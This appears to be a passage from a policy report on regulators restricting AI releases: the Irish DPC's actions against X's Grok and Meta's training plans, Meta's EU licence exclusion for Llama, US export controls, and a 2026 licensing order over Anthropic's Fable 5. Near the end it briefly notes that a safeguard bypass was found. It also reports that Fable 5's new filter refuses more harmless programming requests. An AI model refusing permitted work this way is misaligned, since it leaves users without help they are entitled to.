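Grok is a chatbot built into X and developed by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. At the time of the dispute, X offered it to paying subscribers. X's Irish subsidiary, then called Twitter International, told the DPC early on, in July 2023, that it was working with xAI on an AI tool to improve search on the platform. In December it submitted an impact assessment of its plan to train later versions of Grok on users' posts, and an assessment of legitimate interest as the plan's legal basis.

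The DPC therefore had the kind of document that Google had failed to provide before its planned launch. It raised concerns about what X told its users and about sensitive data that posts might contain, such as information on health or political opinions. X identified safeguards it should have in place before training began, mainly clearer information for users and a way for them to opt out.

X began processing the posts on 7 May 2024 without those safeguards. Users could object only by making their accounts private or contacting the company. X added a dedicated opt-out in mid-July, but some users did not get it right away because of what X called a technical mistake. The DPC learned in July that training had begun early and immediately asked X to stop, but X declined.

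The DPC told the court that X had also refused its request to defer the planned August launch of the next version of Grok. It argued that X had trained the new version on the disputed data, so launching it would make the problem worse. Infosecurity Magazine reports the same claims. The DPC's later annual report mentions only the request to stop processing.

### Section 134 and the High Court

Under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, the DPC can ask the High Court to make a company suspend, restrict or stop its processing of personal data. It can do this when it considers that it must act urgently to protect people's rights. The DPC therefore has to persuade a court first, whereas in Italy the Garante's president had stopped ChatGPT's data processing acting alone.

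The DPC's usual process is much slower. As lead authority in a cross-border case, it must investigate, send a draft decision to the other European authorities concerned and consider their objections. If the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute. This process could not have produced a decision before a launch planned for the same month.

No lead authority in Europe had taken such a step before, and the DPC had never used section 134. Judge Leonie Reynolds agreed on 6 August 2024 to hear the case quickly, and the hearing was two days later. The DPC wanted an order barring the use of X users' personal data to develop, train or refine any AI system, according to The Journal's *X gives undertaking to High Court to temporarily cease processing data*. X's lawyer called the proposed orders "draconian" and said they could prevent X from running its platform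 in Europe. The lawyer also said X had always complied with the GDPR and had used less than 0.001 percent of European users' public posts for training.

X asked for more time to prepare its defence. The judge was reluctant to allow this while X went on using the data, and agreed to adjourn only if X gave an undertaking, a formal promise to the court. A party that breaks an undertaking can be punished for contempt, so the promise bound X much more tightly than a regulator's request would have. The undertaking was not a court order, and the court never decided whether X had broken the law.

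### What X gave up

According to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024), the undertaking covered only the personal data that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024 from public posts by users in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. On this wording, the dates refer to when X processed a post, so the undertaking would also cover a post from 2015 if X had processed it for training in June 2024. X promised to stop using this data to train Grok from 10.30 the next morning.

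The undertaking did not cover posts that X first processed after 1 August. The DPC describes the earlier period as the one in which the safeguards were not in place, which suggests that it considered them in place by 1 August. X also did not promise to withdraw or retrain a model, or to delay a launch.

On 4 September X agreed to keep to the undertaking permanently, and the court struck out the case. X had deleted the datasets containing the posts. If X's figure of 0.001 percent was right, it gave up very little training material.

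The case did not visibly delay Grok-2, the version whose launch the DPC had wanted to defer. xAI released a test version to paying X users on 13 August, five days after the hearing and within the month the DPC had named in court. The DPC had not given an exact date, so a delay of a few days is possible.

It also remains unclear whether Grok-2 was trained on the disputed posts. The DPC said that it was, but its announcement of 4 September quotes the judge as saying that X was using the data for "the Grok 1 I think it is" (Data Protection Commission, 2024). Because the parties settled, nobody had to establish whether the DPC or the judge was right.

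The Grok intervention blocked training. It permanently ended X's use of one set of data, but Europeans did not lose access to any product.

### Later inquiries into Grok

The DPC opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025. It is examining whether X had a lawful basis for using publicly accessible posts by users in the EEA, whether X could reuse them for a new purpose, and whether it gave people enough information. By the end of the year, X had answered several rounds of questions and the DPC was still gathering information. In 2024, the DPC had taken only a few weeks to learn that training had begun, go to court and obtain the undertaking.

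In February 2026 the DPC opened another inquiry, after users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people. X could face a fine of up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, according to Gript. The European Commission had begun investigating X a month earlier under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Both Irish inquiries concern a product already in use, and neither began with an order to suspend it.

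### Why Google waited and X did not

Google lost little by postponing Bard's EU launch. Bard was not yet open in the EU, so no users there lost access, and Google could keep offering it in 180 other countries. The DPC wanted documents and better notices, which Google could produce in a few weeks. X, by contrast, had been processing Europeans' posts for more than two months when the DPC asked it to stop. Keeping Grok-2 out of Europe would not have removed those posts from the training data, and X had by then introduced an opt-out, which it could present as the solution.

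Google had also recently seen what could happen if it went ahead. ChatGPT had become available again in Italy only six weeks before the DPC's statement, and Bard raised many of the same questions. But such examples do not always persuade companies. Meta paused its AI training on Europeans' posts at the DPC's request in June 2024, yet X refused a similar request a month later.

A general willingness to obey regulators explains Google's decision less well. In 2024 Google sued the DPC to stop an inquiry into how people open Google accounts. The High Court let most of the inquiry continue but ordered the DPC to pay 70 percent of Google's legal costs. Google was willing to fight when it thought enough was at stake, and it probably didn't think a four-week delay to Bard in Europe was worth a fight.

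The DPC also had weaker legal grounds for blocking Grok's launch than for challenging the use of people's posts to train it. Processing those posts clearly falls under the GDPR, but European authorities had not yet agreed whether personal data used in training remains personal data inside the finished model. If it does not, a data protection authority has much weaker grounds for stopping the release of a trained model. The DPC put this question to the European Data Protection Board on the day the Grok case ended, and the Board answered in December 2024, four months after Grok-2's release.

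## Meta's AI assistant and open Llama models in Europe

In June 2024 Meta paused a plan to train its AI models on the public posts of Facebook and Instagram users in Europe, after the Irish and British data protection authorities objected. It also postponed the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI. A month later it decided to withhold from the EU its next open-weights models that accept images, although it would still release a text-only model there. The authorities are known to have asked only for the pause in training, though press accounts often treat these decisions as a single regulatory block.

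| What Meta held back | Did an authority ask? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Training on European users' public posts, from June 2024 | Yes, in Ireland and Britain | Meta went ahead in Britain by November 2024 and in the EU on 27 May 2025 |
| The Meta AI assistant, from June 2024 | No known request | A limited version reached the EU in March 2025 |
| Llama models that take images, from July 2024 | No known request | Meta's licences for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 exclude EU developers |

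Llama is a family of language models whose weights Meta publishes for download. Meta AI is a chatbot that runs on Llama inside Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted to train Llama itself on users' posts, so the dispute over this plan was the closest any European case before 2025 came to a government stopping an open-weights release.

### The pause in training

Meta told the DPC in March 2024 that it planned to train its language model on content that adults in the EU and EEA had shared publicly. According to *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024), Meta began notifying users on 22 May and sent more than two billion emails and in-app messages, each with a link to an objection form. It planned to use public posts, comments, photos and captions, but not private messages between friends or content from accounts of people under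 18. Like OpenAI in Italy, Meta relied on legitimate interest rather than consent. The new privacy policy was due to take effect on 26 June.

On 6 June the advocacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints in 11 European countries, asking the authorities to halt the plan under the GDPR's urgency procedure. noyb (2024) argued that the EU's Court of Justice had already rejected legitimate interest as a basis for Meta's advertising, and that Meta had admitted it could not separate sensitive data, such as political opinions, from other data. It also read the new privacy policy as covering far more than public posts, including data from dormant accounts going back to 2007. noyb argued that the matter was urgent because Meta offered no way to remove a person's data after training, so a later ban would come too late.

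Meta announced the pause on 14 June. In an update to his post, Fratta wrote that Meta was disappointed by the DPC's "request", on behalf of the European authorities, to delay the training. Britain's ICO used the same word in its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024), saying it was pleased that Meta had "responded to our request to pause and review" the plans.

The Data Protection Commission's *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024) welcomed "the decision by Meta to pause", which had followed "intensive engagement". A year later, the DPC wrote that it had raised its concerns with Meta, which then told it of the pause. None of these accounts mentions an order, although Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Meta "was ordered to pause". The pause was a response to a regulator's request, and the evidence for this is stronger than in the Bard case because both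 Meta and one of the authorities described it as a request.

The reason for the request is less clear. Schrems credited noyb's complaints, according to The Irish Times' *Meta pauses AI plans for Europe after Irish regulator request*, and the timing supports him, since Meta paused the plan eight days after noyb filed them. But the DPC had been discussing the plan with Meta since March, and Norway's authority had publicly called its legality doubtful two days before the complaints. Meta told Axios that regulators gave it only minimal feedback before it announced the plan in May, then sent dozens of questions from across the region a couple of weeks after the pause. Most likely, authorities outside Ireland became involved late, and the DPC could no longer let the plan go ahead on its own judgement.

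Schrems also pointed out that the pause was not legally binding. Unlike X, which gave a court a formal undertaking over Grok that August, Meta could have resumed training whenever it was willing to risk an order. It still waited more than 11 months in the EU.

### The assistant's delay

Meta unveiled its assistant in the United States in September 2023 and extended it across its platforms in April 2024, according to The News International (2025). It planned to bring the assistant to Europe during 2024 but put off the launch when it paused the training. Fratta said that without local information Meta could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience" and so could not launch Meta AI there yet.

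By Meta's account, the DPC's request concerned only training. Schrems called Meta's reaction something like "collective punishment" and said the company could have launched its AI in Europe with users' consent.

Meta AI began to reach the EU in the week of 20 March 2025, nine months after the pause. The rollout covered 41 European countries and 21 overseas territories, according to Meta's *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025). The assistant could chat in six languages and search the web, but Europeans did not get the image generation that Americans had been using since 2023. Maginative's *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities* reported that Meta had used no EU users' data to train the assistant.

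The assistant launched two months before Meta began training on Europeans' posts, so Meta could have launched it without them all along. This weakens the explanation Meta gave in June 2024. Meta may have believed that the product would be noticeably worse without the posts, or it may have hoped that withholding it would pressure the regulators. By March 2025, Meta was blaming Europe's "complex regulatory system" in general.

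Some reporters attributed the delay directly to the DPC. *Meta AI to be rolled out in Italy, EU* (2025), from the Italian news agency ANSA, stated that the Irish authority "had stopped the release" in June 2024. The DPC's request did lead to the delay, in that Meta cited the pause as its reason. But Meta itself chose to hold back the assistant, so the case fits legal self-withholding better than a government block.

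### Multimodal Llama and the EU exclusion

On 17 July 2024 Axios reported that Meta would also withhold its next multimodal models from the EU, a month after Apple announced a similar delay. These models were meant to handle images, audio and video as well as text. Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". It would still release a larger text-only version of Llama 3 in the EU.

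No authority is known to have asked for this. According to Axios, Meta's difficulty was with training models on European customers' data under the GDPR and was unrelated to the AI Act.

Meta wrote an EU exclusion into the terms of Llama 3.2, which it released on 25 September 2024. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) grants a free worldwide licence to use, copy, modify and redistribute the models, but it incorporates a separate use policy. Under that policy, as quoted in Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, the rights to the multimodal models "are not being granted to you" if you live in the EU or your company has its main place of business there. People who only use a product containing such a model are exempt.

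Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains how this works in practice:

- An American company may build a product on the multimodal models and sell it in the EU.
- Its developers may work on the product from an office in the EU.
- An EU resident employed directly by a company outside the EU may use the models for work, but not for private projects.
- An EU company may not help develop or distribute the models, even if it belongs to the same group as a company that may.

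The exclusion therefore mainly affects European businesses and independent developers. For example, a start-up in Berlin is not allowed to build on the model, even though an American competitor can sell a service that runs on it to customers in Berlin.

Meta backed up the licence with a technical barrier. Hugging Face showed visitors a notice that Meta had disallowed access to the model in the EU. This stops casual downloads, but users can get around it with a VPN. The licence also lets people outside the EU redistribute the weights. They must include the agreement, which contains the EU exclusion, with every copy, but this does not technically prevent anyone from opening the file.

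To enforce the licence, Meta would have to discover the unlicensed use and take action. A large European company with lawyers and customers who ask about licences has good reason to comply, while a hobbyist running a copy at home faces little risk. Withholding a licence is therefore reasonably effective at keeping open weights out of commercial products, but a poor way to keep them out of a territory.

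### The British contrast

Britain's data protection law is nearly identical to the EU's, and the ICO had also asked for a pause. Yet Meta told Axios that it did not face the same uncertainty in Britain and planned to release the multimodal models there. By November 2024 Meta had gone ahead with training on British users' data, and the ICO was monitoring this but had not required it to stop, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024). The pause lasted less than five months in Britain, compared with more than 11 in the EU.

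The wording of the law cannot explain that gap. A Meta representative told Axios that European regulators were taking much longer than others to interpret existing law. This is plausible, because the ICO can decide alone, while the DPC has to win the support of the other European authorities and had to wait until December 2024 for the European Data Protection Board to answer its main legal questions. The contrast supports Meta's complaint that regulators were slow and unpredictable, but it also suggests that the GDPR itself did not forbid what Meta wanted to do.

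It explains much less about why Meta withheld finished models. Meta had paused the training in the EU, so Llama 3.2 should not have contained the disputed posts. The exclusion also fits the GDPR poorly. The clause names only the European Union, although Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein also apply the regulation. It also lets companies elsewhere sell products containing the models to people in the EU, so it does little to keep the models away from Europeans' personal data.

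Meta may have wanted to limit its exposure to laws that applied only in the EU, regardless of what it told Axios about the AI Act. It may also have wanted European companies to experience the drawbacks of regulation and complain to their governments. No public evidence establishes Meta's motives, and its explanation is at best incomplete.

### The Board's opinion on AI models

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, adopted on 17 December 2024, answers the DPC's questions in general terms and does not rule on Meta's plan. The DPC had asked when a model counts as anonymous, whether legitimate interest can justify training and using a model, and what follows if a developer trained one unlawfully.

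Anonymity matters because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. Hamburg's data protection authority had argued in July 2024 that large language models are not personal data. The Board declined to adopt this as a general rule. It wrote that authorities must assess each model individually, and that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant:

- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model
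- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident

The assessment must cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. This test is probably harder to pass for open weights than for a hosted chatbot, because people who have the file can attack it for as long as they like without the developer's filters.

The Board set out a three-step test for legitimate interest. First, the developer must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest. Second, the processing must be necessary, with no less intrusive way of achieving the same purpose. Third, the rights and interests of the people concerned must not override the developer's, which depends partly on whether they could reasonably expect this use of their data. Additional safeguards, such as an unconditional opt-out before training or a waiting period between collecting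 the data and using it, can decide the third step in the developer's favor, but safeguards that the law already requires do not count.

Meta could use this answer because the Board had accepted that consent was not the only possible basis for training and had listed measures that would strengthen a developer's case.

The Board listed remedies for unlawful training that extend to erasing the model. It also said that if the same developer later uses a model that still holds the unlawfully processed data, the authority must judge from the circumstances how far the original breach affects that use. An order to delete the data would also prevent the developer from using that data later.

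Under the opinion, a company that deploys another developer's model should first make an appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. The check should cover where the data came from and whether an authority or a court has found a breach, and how thorough it must be depends on the risks. This matters most for open weights, because an authority cannot recall copies of Llama that people have already downloaded, but a finding against Meta would create a legal problem for every European company that uses one.

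If the developer has made the model anonymous, the original breach does not affect the model's later operation. The Board warned that merely asserting anonymity is not enough. The GDPR would still apply to new personal data, such as users' prompts, but the breach would not make processing that data unlawful.

### Training begins in May 2025

After the opinion, Meta revised its plan and gave the Data Protection Commission (DPC) new documents. On 14 April 2025 it announced that it would soon begin training in the EU, and it later set the start for 27 May. *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), published on 21 May, lists the changes Meta made on the DPC's recommendations. Users got longer notice and a simpler in-app objection form. Meta also updated its risk assessments and its measures for filtering data and removing identifying details. The DPC required Meta to report on how well the safeguards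 worked, with the report due in October 2025. The DPC did not declare the training lawful, but it raised no objection to the start date.

A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, had meanwhile asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent ban. It argued that legitimate interest was not enough, that the posts might contain sensitive information, and that data could hardly be retrieved once it was in a model. It also argued that Meta would break the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, by combining data from Facebook and Instagram.

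The hearing on 22 May seems to have gone badly for Meta. *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025), a law professor's critique, draws on accounts from two people who attended, one of them from the consumer organisation's side. According to them, the judges said the plan would clearly violate the Digital Markets Act and suggested that Meta wait two or three months or start with data from one platform, but Meta refused. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, announced that he would start an urgency procedure to stop the training in Germany.

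The next day the court ruled for Meta. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, the court found after a preliminary examination that Meta had a legitimate purpose and no equally effective but less intrusive way to achieve it. Users had known about the plan since 2024 and could object. The court also found no breach of the Digital Markets Act, because Meta would not be combining an individual user's data from the two services. The ruling was final in the urgent proceedings, but the consumer organisation could still bring a full case.

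Pesch criticises the court for relying on the DPC's one-page statement, which appeared the night before the hearing and cited no provision of the GDPR. The strongest legal objection is that the GDPR does not accept legitimate interest as a basis for processing sensitive data, such as information about health. The court held that the purpose of the stricter rules for such data did not require it to apply them here. Germany's federal data protection commissioner called the decision "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*.

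Meta started training on 27 May, and Fuchs dropped the urgency procedure the same day. After the ruling, Hamburg's authority considered it unsuitable to act in Germany alone and wanted European regulators to take a consistent approach, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information order*. Fuchs later told Computer Weekly that his office still believed the training should stop. In June, a Dutch foundation, SOMI, made another attempt to stop the training, before a court in Schleswig-Holstein. On 12 August the court dismissed its application as not urgent because SOMI had known about the plan since April.

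National authorities therefore had the power to impose a temporary ban throughout, and noyb asked 11 of them to use it in 2024. Fuchs came close to using it in 2025, but by then the DPC had accepted Meta's plan and a German court had provisionally found it lawful.

### Later licences

The EU exclusion outlasted the pause that preceded it. Meta kept the exclusion clause for Llama 3.3, prompting a developer to ask on Hugging Face whether Europeans could use the model (ptrdvn, in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*). Meta replied that the clause did not affect Llama 3.3 because the model was text only.

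Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with the same wording in its terms, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces. The wording had far more effect this time because every Llama 4 model Meta published takes images. European developers could still use the text versions of Llama 3.2, but they had no licence for any Llama 4 model. Meta kept the exclusion when it began training on Europeans' posts in May 2025, and its FAQ still listed it for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 in August 2026.

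That month Meta released a multimodal model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that excludes no country (Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026)). It also plans to publish the weights of a second model, Muse Spark 1.2, according to Fortune (2026). By then, European developers had gone almost two years without a licence for any of Meta's open multimodal models. No authority is known to have asked Meta to withhold any of those models.

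## United States export controls on AI software

In the cases so far, European authorities relied on data protection law, but the United States has no general federal law of that kind. The closest it had to a power over releases was the Commerce Department's export licensing system. Before 2025 the department brought into effect only one control written specifically for AI software, which covered a narrow class of tools for analysing satellite and aerial images. In June 2026 it applied export control law to two general-purpose models from Anthropic, which the company then switched off worldwide.

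### The 2020 rule on geospatial software

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the rule on 6 January 2020. It took effect the same day, and BIS invited comments only afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) created a control entry numbered 0D521. The entry covers software for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network widely used to recognise objects in pictures, to analyse geospatial images and point clouds. A point cloud is a set of measured points that together map a surface. The entry applies only to a product with all four of these features:

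- It has a graphical interface in which the user marks objects, such as vehicles or houses, to produce positive and negative examples of the thing sought.
- It makes the positive examples more alike by adjusting their scale, colour and rotation.
- It trains the network to detect the object from both sets of examples.
- It uses the trained network to identify objects by matching their rotational pattern with that of the examples.

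An analyst could use such a program to mark pictures of a missile launcher and then search new satellite images for other launchers. BIS did not name this or any other use, and gave only the standard reason for the whole category, that the items "may provide a significant military or intelligence advantage" or that foreign policy justifies the control.

Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada, and officials judged each application individually. The only exception was for the US government's own use. The rule also applied inside the United States, where showing controlled source code to a foreign national counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020) points out that engineers on work visas might need a licence to see source code they had written.

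The definition left out most AI software. Software that lacks one of the four features probably falls outside the entry, according to the law firm WSGR, although separate programs that together have all four could fall within it. The product must also be "specially designed" for the purpose. A general tool that can train networks on satellite images does not qualify unless someone developed it for that use, according to another law firm, Paul Hastings. A finished model would rarely have qualified on its own, since it has no interface for marking images and does not train anything.

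Akin Gump nevertheless called the entry the first export control explicitly covering a type of AI software with both civilian and military uses. It also warned that vague terms could broaden the control. BIS had not defined "geospatial", which might include the laser sensors on cars, and "rotational pattern" might describe a common feature of image recognition.

### How the control lapsed

BIS had put the software in a temporary category, created in 2012 for items that seem to need control but are not yet on the regular list. A classification there lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, for a year each time, if the United States has proposed the same control to its international partners. In this case, the partners were the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods. For any extension beyond three years, a senior official must determine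 that it serves the national interest.

The Wassenaar members did not hold their 2020 annual meeting because of the pandemic, and BIS extended the control in January 2021 (Thompson Hine, *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software*, 2021). A year later BIS extended it again, until 6 January 2023, explaining that the group's limited talks in 2021 had left too little time to discuss the proposal (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement*, 2022).

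The control almost certainly lapsed on that date. The Bureau of Industry and Security must publish any extension, and its official table of these items, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* (2025), lists none after January 2022. CustomsMobile's June 2026 copy of *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* has the same end date. The expired entry is still in the table, so the control may appear to be in force. Since 2023 the software has belonged to the residual class of items that are subject to the regulations but not on the control list. Such items need no licence for most destinations.

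There is little evidence of the rule's effects during its three years. *Issuance of Export Control Regulations*, from the US national laboratory Berkeley Lab, explained to staff how to comply. *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences*, from the optics society SPIE, raised concerns about possible side effects when it was still unclear whether the Wassenaar members would accept the control. Neither measured an effect, and BIS gave no count of licences when it renewed the control in 2022. The rule was a government block because it forbade the release of a product abroad without permission, but no specific product is known to have stayed off a foreign market because of it.

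### Why general models fell outside export control

The Commerce Control List had no entry for general-purpose models or their weights before 2025. Even if it had, the Commerce Department would have had trouble restricting the two usual forms of release.

Section 734.7 of the export regulations largely exempts published software, including model weights that anyone can download. Once the weights are public, people can send them abroad without a licence, even to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects this exemption with the US Constitution's protection of free access to information. The exemption made open weights the hardest kind of release to control. A federal report in July 2024 advised against restricting them for the time being.

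A developer that kept its model's weights and offered access only through an app or a programming interface could instead cite advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS took the position that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions ever since, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). BIS added in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" does not necessarily release the technology behind it.

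Many in Congress also seem to have thought that the Commerce Department lacked the power to restrict foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring such use under export control and would have been largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. The bill was still pending that June.

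An export clearly took place only when a developer sent a copy of its private weights abroad or gave a foreign employee access to them. The Biden administration tried to control such exports in January 2025, in its last days in office, through the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule dealt mainly with exports of advanced chips, but it also put model weights on the control list for the first time. It exempted published weights and covered closed weights only for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

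The rule never had any practical effect on developers. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026). Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded, whereas Mayer Brown refers to a policy of not enforcing it. Even if it had been in force, the rule would not have restricted ordinary users of a hosted model, since they never receive its weights.

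### The executive order of June 2026

A year later, the same administration wanted to see the most capable models before their release because they could be used in cyberattacks. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government and the developer would choose together. Earlier drafts had provided for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

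The order ruled out using this framework to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the limit applies only to that section of the order and left Commerce's existing powers unchanged. Ten days later, Commerce used those powers to require Anthropic to obtain licences.

### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic had been restricting access to its Mythos models since April because they were skilled at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On 9 June it released two versions of a new model: Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners who use it to find and repair such weaknesses, and Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, for the public. The government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in a Reuters report, Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic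 models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Three days after the release, at 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordering it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the requirement as applying "until further notice" and reports the threat of criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

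Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. As in Italy in 2023, the authority had ordered something narrower than a shutdown, but the developer shut down the service because it saw no other way to comply.

The letter was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells a single company in confidence that certain transactions now need a licence. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security reports that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop American companies from supplying chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, but that the scope of this one was unprecedented.

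Lutnick cited two legal grounds:

- Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce can impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- Under section 744.22 of the export regulations, BIS can require a licence if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

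The letter did not explain how Fable 5 might reach foreign spies. The explanation depended on a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors and suppliers of computing power, who had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. If anyone could use the public model for serious hacking, a foreign intelligence service could too.

### The dispute over the risk

The public heard the government's case mainly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated a serious flaw, and that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused and put its consumer product ahead of safety. He described the export control as a reluctant last resort.

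Anthropic gave a very different account that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which exposed a few minor weaknesses that other public models could also find. The company obeyed the order but argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such techniques, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases.

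Later tests support Anthropic on the technical point, though Anthropic ran them itself. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The government has not published its own assessment. It may have had evidence it could not share, but it did not apply the same control to the other models Anthropic named.

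If Sacks was right about the earlier request, the case moved from request to formal order very quickly. The person close to Anthropic whom Reuters quoted also said the administration had contacted the company on the Friday the letter arrived. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites Politico's reporting that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Lutnick needed only a letter to issue the order, whereas the Irish regulator had to go to court after X refused its request over Grok.

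Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, as saying he could not tell whether the order targeted Anthropic specifically or reflected extreme caution about national security. Others blamed the company, which had advertised Mythos as too dangerous for general release. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, wrote that a government will eventually believe a company that keeps describing its product as a munition.

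### The return of both models

On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the restriction. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a second letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Bove, the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick could change it at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the licence requirement, so the less protected model returned first, which makes sense if the government's main concern was who could use the models.

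He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. According to DW, Anthropic committed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of restoring the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

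Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. As a result, Fable 5 now refuses more harmless programming requests. A weakness in the old safeguards had prompted the order, but Anthropic says that Commerce Department researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Like the settlement, Italy's order against ChatGPT ended after negotiations and changes to the product. But the Garante had published its conditions with deadlines, while people outside the Anthropic talks learned what the company had to do only after it had complied.

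### Was access to Fable an export?

Most of the legal criticism concerned the claim that using a hosted model amounts to exporting it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the letter as extending laws on transfers of sensitive technology to the mere use of a model. Mayer Brown notes that this contradicts BIS's three advisory opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out.

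Commerce has not published a legal defence, but commentators have suggested two. The first relies on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. On this view, access lets a foreign competitor extract the technology itself. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreign national the compiled program as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make giving a foreign national access to a model a deemed export.

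The second defence is based on the model's answers. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein argues that some outputs, such as help with a cyberattack, might qualify. This argument seems stronger, because the user does receive the answer. But it fits the letter poorly, since Lutnick restricted the whole model, including its help with recipes and spreadsheets, and did not name any controlled item that its answers would help to build. To justify a ban that broad, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about this.

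The weights are the clearest case of a technology that export controls could cover. But a control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to repair the safeguards, as Rozenshtein points out. The second letter's exemption for foreign staff reduced that problem only for Mythos 5.

Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exemption for published software, because so many people had access to Fable 5. This argument is less convincing, because the exemption makes most sense for software that people can copy and pass on. The public could use Fable 5, but nobody outside Anthropic and its partners could obtain a copy.

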